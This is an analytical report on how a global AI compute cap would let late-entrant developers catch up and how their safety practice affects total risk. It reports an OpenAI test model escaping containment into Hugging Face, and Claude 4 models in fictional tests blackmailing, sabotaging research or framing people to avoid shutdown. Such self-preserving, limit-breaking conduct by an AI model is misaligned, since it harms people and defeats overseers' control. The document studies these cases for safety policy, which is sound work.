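# Safety practice and regulatory capacity among late entrants to frontier AI under a global compute cap

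## How a compute cap would let other developers catch up

A global compute cap is a proposed international limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its advocates want to hold the most capable systems roughly where they are until researchers know how to control stronger ones. No such cap exists. If governments adopted one, it would first restrict the incumbents, the developers already at the frontier, which today are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other firms and states could keep increasing the computation they use, and over months or years they would reach the limit too. People disagree about whether these late entrants would be as careful as the incumbents. One view is that they would have smaller safety teams, weaker testing and less capable regulators, and that the overall danger depends on the least careful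 developer. The opposing view is that incumbents publish many of their safety methods, so late entrants can adopt them with little effort.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the counts are so large that people mostly talk about the exponent. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute appeals to treaty drafters because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

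### What the proposals would forbid

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. He wrote the proposal for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the figure reflects the state of AI at that time. Above this "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC, a secure research institute run jointly by the signatory states, could train models. A company working between this level and a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no figure, would have to show a regulator positive evidence that its model's risks were acceptably low. To reach a global rule, he proposes that one major country, the United States or the United Kingdom, impose a national cap and then draft a treaty for the rest.

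The same figure appears in a more detailed plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. If each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, which is a reasonable assumption, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

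About 320 H100s, costing some $10 million, could perform 10^24 operations in three months. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would therefore be lower than the compute used to train models already in use when they wrote. Their draft permits the continued use of existing AI, so incumbents would keep the stronger models they had trained before the cap, and a newcomer could match only the models that incumbents may still train. At a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a three-month run would need about 32,000 H100s, or $1 billion of hardware, which would limit possible late entrants to large companies and determined states.

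Late in 2026 the leading developers began to discuss limits of their own, on capability rather than compute. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but do not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

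Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, the quantity that perplexity expresses, and offered to work on shared measures. He also warned that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, and a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on that stage.

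Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap in the proposal might be. It covers reasoning models with open weights, whose parameters the developer has published for download and can neither recall nor supervise in use. Among models of equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did along the whole open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the incumbents' closed models. A compute cap has a similar gap, since better algorithms and better data get more capability out of the same number of operations. Miotti would have MAGIC revise the threshold as this happens, while Scher and colleagues would restrict the research behind these improvements.

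### Why a ceiling removes the leaders' advantage

The clearest account of how followers catch up is a formal model by Pilz and colleagues, built to study falling training costs rather than the effects of a treaty. It expresses a model's performance p as a function of the compute budget b, p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. The budget depends on the money invested, i, and on how much computation a dollar buys, so b = f_h(i). Both functions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

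As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, any fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In their illustration, a large investor stays ahead of both an individual and a secondary company with a moderate budget. The large investor is the first to reach the performance needed for some capability X, followed by the company and later the individual. The same improvements also help the large investor, who is well past X by the time the individual reaches it.

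In practice, leading developers have widened their lead by raising their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, write that leaders continue to show the highest performance only "absent a ceiling on absolute performance". At a ceiling, greater compute efficiency no longer improves the leader's performance (the performance effect), but it still lets other developers reach existing capabilities with less compute (the access effect). For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is too little room for improvement for any developer to gain a meaningful lead.

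Pilz and colleagues discuss natural ceilings, set by what a task allows. A compute cap is a legal ceiling, and it limits b rather than p. The incumbent can no longer spend more money on a larger training run, so it loses its main advantage in the model. Unless the treaty also restricts research, f_a keeps rising for both the incumbent and the follower. The follower therefore closes the gap in compute, leaving mostly a gap in know-how, which could be considerable. Pilz and colleagues observe that by 2023 frontier developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, and that advances spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who changed companies. Incumbents would also keep their customers and a larger stock of chips for running models, because the cap applies only to training.

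Suppose that the cap is 10^26 FLOP, that the incumbents are already at it, and that a follower can afford 10^25 on a budget that stays flat in dollars. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Pilz and colleagues report that chip performance per dollar doubles every two years and that the operations needed for a given result halve every nine months, though the nine-month figure comes from image recognition and is only a stand-in for language models. Together, these rates make a given result about 3.6 times cheaper each year.

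At 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes 1.8 years, so about 22 months after the cap begins, the follower can train a model as good as the incumbents' best was on the first day. That would be enough to catch up under a capability limit fixed at the first day's level. Under a pure compute cap, the follower would still be behind, because the incumbents will have spent the same 22 months getting more out of their 10^26 operations. To match them, the follower needs 10^26 operations of its own, which it can afford after 6.6 years through cheaper chips alone, or after 3.3 years if it also doubles its spending every two years.

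| Years after the cap | Follower's training compute (flat budget) | Incumbents' lead in compute with the cap | Incumbents' lead in compute without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 times | 40 times |
| 6 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.25 times | 80 times |

The last column assumes that incumbents without a cap would double their spending every two years, a rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for large investors.

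Secret methods would push these dates back, and restrictions on research would push them back further. If the incumbents' private algorithms make their training twice as efficient, a follower training at the compute cap would need another nine months to close the gap at the rate used here. If a treaty actually stopped algorithmic progress, the follower could gain only from cheaper chips, and the 22 months would become 6.6 years. The research bans in Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore slow the followers as well as the leaders.

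### How far behind the followers are

Real followers have caught up much faster than the one in the example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap is again tenfold. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 appeared only 130 days after a proprietary model first reached the same score. Something besides the general fall in the compute needed must have helped.

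Epoch AI considers three ways followers could catch up. The first, inventing better algorithms, is unlikely to favour followers, because leaders have more compute for experiments and probably stronger staff. The second is copying. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. The third is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a leader's model. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

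That conclusion applies to a frontier that keeps moving. Under a cap, the frontier would move far more slowly, so help that gets a follower most of the way there would matter much more. Incumbents could respond by keeping their best models from the public, though they would lose some revenue. Rule-writers would also face a problem, because a limit that counted only the operations used for the follower's own model would miss the computation that went into the model it learned from.

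The most careful measurement of the current gap comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated the ability of each AI model using a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, a model eight months older, whereas DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months. On familiar mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek V4 scored within six points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on PortBench, a private CAISI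 test in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming language.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag on cyber tasks alone in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, was the strongest open-weight model. It did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind. It also warns that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

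It is unclear from later figures whether the gap is closing. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. CAISI notes, however, that its estimate for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

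General ability seems to spread faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months as of September. On 3 December Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. He dates the frontier by publicly available models, so the true lag is longer if incumbents are holding back stronger ones.

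If a cap stopped the incumbents tomorrow and the nearest followers kept their present pace, the followers would catch up in about the time they now lag, roughly three to eight months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if only the United States paused, the closest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused, the next developer in line might take a couple of years. The low end of the three-to-eight-month range may be too low, because CAISI's results suggest that followers look closest to the frontier on well-known tests, and the last stretch may be slower than a public index implies. All these estimates also concern parity in capability. If the cap were set at 10^24 FLOP, several followers would already have reached it, since they have trained models with more compute than that.

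### Who the late entrants would be

Young firms in countries with an established AI industry, such as xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, can hire from the incumbents and work with officials who have dealt with AI companies before. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral. Such firms are not necessarily short of chips. Epoch AI judges that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that xAI had enough compute but lacked something else.

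Chinese firms close behind the frontier, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, are in nearly the opposite position. They have shown that they can build strong models, but American export controls limit their chip supply. Their number is growing. In its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, CAISI remarked on how many Chinese companies were now working at China's own frontier and at the global open-weight frontier.

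States that start national programmes are the least predictable group. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A state without an AI industry might have to create a developer and the body that oversees it at about the same time. How many states would try depends heavily on the level of the cap, because more of them could afford $10 million of chips than $1 billion.

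A comparison of any of these entrants with the incumbents has to assess the developer and the state separately. Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its own models: its staffing, testing, training methods, security and release rules. Many developers publish part of this as a safety framework, a policy listing which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of risk.

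Evaluation capacity is the people, tools, computing power and access needed to find out what a model can do and tends to do. Developers and governments can both have it, and it matters that someone other than the developer does. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its model look two months behind, but an outside body with private tests estimated that it was eight months behind.

Regulatory capacity is a state's legal power and practical ability to inspect developers, judge their evidence and stop them. Miotti proposes that governments test the practical ability with drills every few months, in which officials contact a developer or its chip supplier and time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

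## The case that the least careful developer sets the risk

The worry about late entrants rests on an idea from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as clean air or a city wall, benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules that matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each member of a group forges one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, because one success is enough for everyone.

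Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city under attack to illustrate three ways a group's safety can depend on its members' efforts. If the defence depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's work adds to it. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

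In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) applies the distinction to problems that countries share, and defines weakest-link goods as those that depend on "the states that contribute the least". Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples of each kind. A single capable country could build missiles to deflect an asteroid. Halting the loss of the ozone layer takes most countries, and eradicating polio takes all of them. Monaco emits too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate, but polio could not be eradicated if it survived there. Failed states can be weak links, which gives every other state a reason to help them. Harack's *Cooperate or perish* extends the reasoning to threats to humanity's survival and concludes that weakest-link risks demand an enormous amount of cooperation.

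*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds all three kinds of public good within AI safety. A breakthrough in making models robust would be a best-shot good, since everyone could use it once somebody found it. Common standards for safety testing need the combined effort of many. Basic safety and monitoring have to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, because "unsafe AI development in any location could generate risks for all".

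### Which AI dangers depend on the weakest developer

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Other people suffer only if the system's actions reach beyond the developer's own computers, but they can. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cyber security test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions. With a more dangerous system, the developer with the poorest containment would expose everyone. (OpenAI is an incumbent, so late entrants have no monopoly on poor containment.)

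Theft of model weights fits the weakest-link rule even more closely, because a thief can choose the victim. Under a cap, several developers would hold models of similar ability, and a thief would have no reason to attack the best-guarded one. If an incumbent doubled its security budget, thieves would mostly target other developers instead. Open release of a dangerous model also fits the rule, since it takes only one willing developer.

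Much misuse mainly harms people near the user, as when criminals use a chatbot for fraud or an employer uses a model that rejects good applicants. This damage adds up across developers, so a careful incumbent reduces the total. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Someone who wanted help with such a weapon would go to the developer with the weakest safeguards, and an epidemic would not stay in that developer's country.

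### How one careless participant lowers everyone's effort

Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less under a weakest-link rule, where the lowest contribution decides the outcome, than when contributions add up. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. People can leave the work to others when contributions add up, but under a weakest-link rule anyone who skimps loses protection too. Varian shows that if all participants are alike, each will choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however large the group is.

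The result depends on the developers being alike. In Varian's model, participant i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and the chance of success depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Effort above the lowest is wasted, so no one makes more effort than the participant with the lowest ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ prefers.

Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any developer makes. A developer working alone would keep adding effort until the chance of failure fell to c/v. An incumbent whose v is 100 times its c would stop at 1 percent, and an entrant whose v is only 33 times its c would stop at 3 percent. Together they end up at 3 percent, because the incumbent has no reason to make more effort than the entrant. The model overstates this effect for AI, because a developer also benefits somewhat from its own caution, for example by facing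 fewer lawsuits. But it explains how a careless entrant could make incumbents less careful as well as adding a risk of its own.

Varian also finds that when participants differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody very careless. If one developer in twenty were reckless, a group of three would have a 14 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of ten would have a 40 percent chance.

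### Who holds the view

Anthropic has rewritten its safety framework on these grounds. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

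That argument suits Anthropic, since it gives a leading company a reason to keep developing AI. It also describes a race with no limit on compute. Under a cap, the careless developer could not advance the frontier by training larger models, but it could still mishandle a model trained at the limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the worst companies "can still be a danger to everyone", however careful the best ones are. He points out that some AI companies have been negligent about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt that they would deal with more exotic dangers. This is a reasonable inference about their character, though a company might neglect one kind of harm and still guard against another that threatened its own survival.

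Critics of the incumbents also accept that the least careful developer sets the risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety framework, notes that other companies could deploy dangerous capabilities even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems. It also finds that the framework asks for an assessment of competitors with a view to tolerating more danger, which would be an example of Varian's mechanism. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, explains that a developer that slows down to secure its weights bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to society.

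### The chance of at least one failure

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe within some period. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If three incumbents each run a 1 percent risk, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0 percent. Adding seven late entrants who are just as careful raises it to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If the entrants each run a 3 percent risk instead, the combined risk is 1 − (0.99³ × 0.97⁷), or 21.6 percent. The larger number of developers accounts for 6.6 percentage points of the increase, and the entrants' worse safety practice accounts for the other 12.0.

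| Developers | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Three incumbents at 1 percent | 3.0 percent | 1 percent |
| Three incumbents and seven entrants, all at 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 1 percent |
| Three incumbents at 1 percent, seven entrants at 3 percent | 21.6 percent | 3 percent |
| Nine developers at 1 percent, one at 14 percent | 21.4 percent | 14 percent |

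Making the entrants as careful as the incumbents would cut the total risk by more than half but still leave it at three times the starting figure. The incumbents can do very little alone to reduce it. If all three became perfectly safe while the entrants stayed at 3 percent, the total would fall only from 21.6 to 19.2 percent.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 AI risks if nothing changes. But they were judging the whole world, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so their estimates cannot be divided among developers.

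When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum (24 percent in the third row, against the exact 21.6), so every developer's carelessness counts and the formula does not strictly describe a weakest link. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) also makes risk depend on a total. In its example, several firms depend on one software service, and a single AI agent that disrupts the service can cost all of them income. Incidents arrive at a rate λX, where X is the total misbehaviour of AI systems across the firms, and each has a probability s of spreading to all the firms. The chance of a common loss is then 1 − e^(−ξX), with ξ = sλ. A single incident can cause this loss, but its probability depends on the total misbehaviour. The least careful developer dominates the risk only if it is much less careful than the others, as in the last row of the table,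 or if a thief or terrorist can single it out.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the simplified formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a group of AI systems run by one developer but rejects it, partly because the developer may notice a failed attempt and tighten its controls before the next. Competing developers could also learn from one another's near misses if someone reported them, and later risks would then be lower than the formula implies.

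Developers may also share the same flaws. Amodei warns that companies use similar training methods, which "may fail in a correlated way", and that the high cost of training may leave most systems descended from a few base models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives AI debate as an example of a method that might fail for everyone who relied on it. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and the method works only if it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods.

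Suppose that half of each developer's 1 percent risk comes from a single flaw that all ten share or all ten avoid. The chance of at least one failure then falls from 9.6 to about 5.4 percent. If failures overlapped completely, the total would equal the largest individual risk, as in the table's last column. Under this true weakest-link rule, extra developers add nothing to the total if they are no worse than the existing ones. However, a shared flaw would affect many developers at once, including those who might otherwise have helped contain the damage.

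### How low the cap would have to be

If a cap lets every developer train up to the same level, that level has to be safe even when the least careful developer trains at it. How much this lowers the cap depends on how quickly risk grows with compute. Suppose that risk doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that one developer is three times as risky as the incumbents at any given level. To offset that factor of three, the cap has to fall by log₂ 3, or about 1.58, tenfold steps, which is a factor of 10^1.58, or about 38. If the incumbents could safely train at 10^26 FLOP, everyone would have to stop at about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

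How low the cap must be depends heavily on how fast risk is assumed to grow with compute. If risk rose tenfold with each tenfold rise in compute, a cap three times lower would be enough to make up for bad practice. If risk rose by only half, the cap would have to be about 500 times lower. A compute cap is therefore less effective at making up for bad practice when compute matters less to safety, which strengthens the case for improving the practice itself.

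If a government cares about total risk rather than the worst single developer, the number of entrants also matters. Three incumbents at 1 percent and seven entrants at 3 percent add up to 24 percent. Keeping the total at its original 3 percent would mean cutting every developer's risk to an eighth. That takes three halvings, so the cap would have to be 1,000 times lower.

A 38-fold adjustment for careless developers would be small compared with the differences between existing proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found oversight thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP in one treaty draft to 10^25 in the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI. These thresholds are not all directly comparable, because some would only trigger regulation while others would reserve training for an international laboratory. But a 10,000-fold spread suggests that advocates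 have not settled how dangerous a given amount of compute is, even when developers are careful.

### Why open weights sharpen the concern

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and repair a safeguard that fails. Once it publishes the weights, users can modify the model and remove the safeguards. The calculation for ten developers then no longer applies, because the risk now depends on everyone with enough hardware to run the model, and some of them may intend harm. If the treaty permits open release at the ceiling, models at the ceiling have to be safe even when the worst user runs them without safeguards.

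Late entrants publish many of the most popular open models. Hall cites Mozilla's finding that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Amazon and OpenAI have also published weights, so open release is not limited to Chinese developers or late entrants.

Tests before an open release also go out of date. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and use a computer's files. Other people can write a better harness long after the release. They could then turn a model that the developer had tested only as a chatbot, perhaps quite thoroughly, into an agent.

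Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would help, because malicious actors could get comparable models from elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a purely national rule, but it is closer to an argument for a global cap, since it implies that one country outside the rules could undo the restraint of the others.

### Would a lower ceiling or better defences solve the problem?

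A supporter of a strict cap could reply that the cap makes the differences between developers unimportant. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that the AI systems of 2010 could not have caused a catastrophe. If the cap held each incumbent's risk to one in 10,000, seven entrants with three times that risk each would bring the total for all ten developers to about 0.24 percent. The entrants would still account for most of the total, but few people would redesign a treaty to address a risk that small.

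This is probably the best reason to want a low ceiling. But it relies on the main point of the weakest-link view, because judging whether a ceiling is low enough requires some idea of how badly the worst developer will behave. A lower ceiling also means more developers can afford to train at the ceiling. If the cap were 38 times lower, the chips for a three-month run at the ceiling would cost about $26 million instead of $1 billion. Some of the newcomers might be more careless than anyone the drafters had in mind.

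Better algorithms would also use up a 38-fold margin in about four years, at the nine-month halving time that Pilz and colleagues cite. Most treaty proposals therefore provide for regular revision, and Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions ranging from once a year to every couple of months. At each revision, the incumbents would have to give up more compute because of somebody else's poor practice, and they might well refuse.

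Another reply is that strong defenders can keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe by reducing what *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* calls s, the chance that an incident spreads. If defenders contained half of all failures, the 21.6 percent risk in the example would fall to 11.4 percent. They would have to contain seven out of eight to bring it back to the 3 percent that the incumbents posed alone.

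Incumbents would be well placed to help because they would have more chips and, if the treaty let them keep using their models from before the cap, stronger models. Varian's analysis of attackers is also encouraging, because in it the attacker gives up if defence is cheap enough relative to what the defender stands to lose. Even open-weight models can help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's model, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

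Amodei doubts that good AI systems can always restrain bad ones. If the systems share the same flaws, the defenders may fail along with the attacker. Some technologies also favour attack so heavily that a few misaligned systems could do great harm even if good ones outnumber them. He worries most about biology, where the potential destruction is very large and defence is hard. Defenders can often fix a software flaw soon after they learn of it, so others may be able to limit the damage if a careless developer releases a model that is good at hacking. If the model helps someone release a new disease, people will be infected before anyone knows the disease exists.

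## The case that published safety methods reach followers cheaply

In the example of three incumbents and seven late entrants, making the entrants as careful as the incumbents would remove 12 percentage points of risk. Optimists expect this to be cheap because an incumbent developing a safety method has to pay for the experiments that fail as well as the one that works, while a follower can read about the result and pay only to apply it. The method can also be shared without being used up, since a training recipe works as well for ten developers as for one.

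Suppose a method costs D to discover and c to copy. An incumbent and n followers would spend (n + 1)D in total if each had to discover it, but D + nc if the followers copied it. With seven followers, a discovery cost of $1 million and a copying cost of $10,000, copying reduces the total from $8 million to $1.07 million. The saving is largest when the research involved many dead ends. Knowledge of how to be careful is closer to a best-shot good, as Blomquist and colleagues noted of breakthroughs in robustness, though care itself may follow the weakest-link rule.

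Incumbents also have more reason to share safety methods than other methods, because a follower that copies them becomes a less dangerous rival, whereas copying techniques that make models more capable reduces the incumbent's lead. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property, sharing much of this research serves every party at "little to no competitive cost". Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the statement.

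### What the main methods involve

In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. The procedure is public, so a follower mostly pays for the comparisons. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta used over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat and that the makers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly 300,000.

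With AI feedback, a capable model grades answers against written instructions, which replaces most of the human labour. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked whether the model had considered the safety of the request, whether its reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters took only 1,000 to 3,000 prompts and eight H200 chips. Training the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, took 15,000 prompts and 1,024 Huawei chips. R1's rate of safe answers on one test rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73.

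A follower can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 existing collections and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, drawing on the usage rules that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy, and GPT-4o scored its answers. The team kept only the answers with full marks and selected a varied set of 1,000 from them.

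Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five small reasoning models on these examples. The average rate of safe responses across four tests rose from 54 to 94 percent, while the average score on five reasoning tests fell from 61.2 to 60.1. The 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards. That is six chip-hours, or $24 even at $4 an hour, a typical rent for the much faster H100. Preparing the examples took far more work, but others can download them. (The licence covers only non-commercial research, so a company would have to build its own set.)

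Filtering the training text is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, rather than teaching it to refuse through feedback and fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed at once. In the full version of the method, a small classifier screens the rest. The resulting models learned much less about these threats and did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained without filtering. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about $11,500 at $4 per GPU-hour, and used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

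That share should be smaller for larger models, because the cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the cost of training also grows with the size of the model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $280 million to rent. If the run used 20 trillion tokens of text, the same filter would cost around $420,000, or 0.15 percent of the rental cost. A developer would need more filters for other dangers, and some would be harder to design. A filter for hacking knowledge is one example, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

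Copying a safety method does little good if the developer can't tell whether it worked, so free testing tools matter too. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, open-source software for building and running tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Petri, another free tool, which simulates hostile multi-turn conversations. One AI model plays the user and another scores the conversation, so a developer can look for misbehaviour without writing a fixed list of questions.

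### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what a discovery involves. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, for example to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test.

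The team first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The model still misbehaved 15 percent of the time. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. Increasing the data nearly threefold, to 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 percent.

A quite different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and Claude answers in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread the relevant part of the constitution and then rewrite each answer. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

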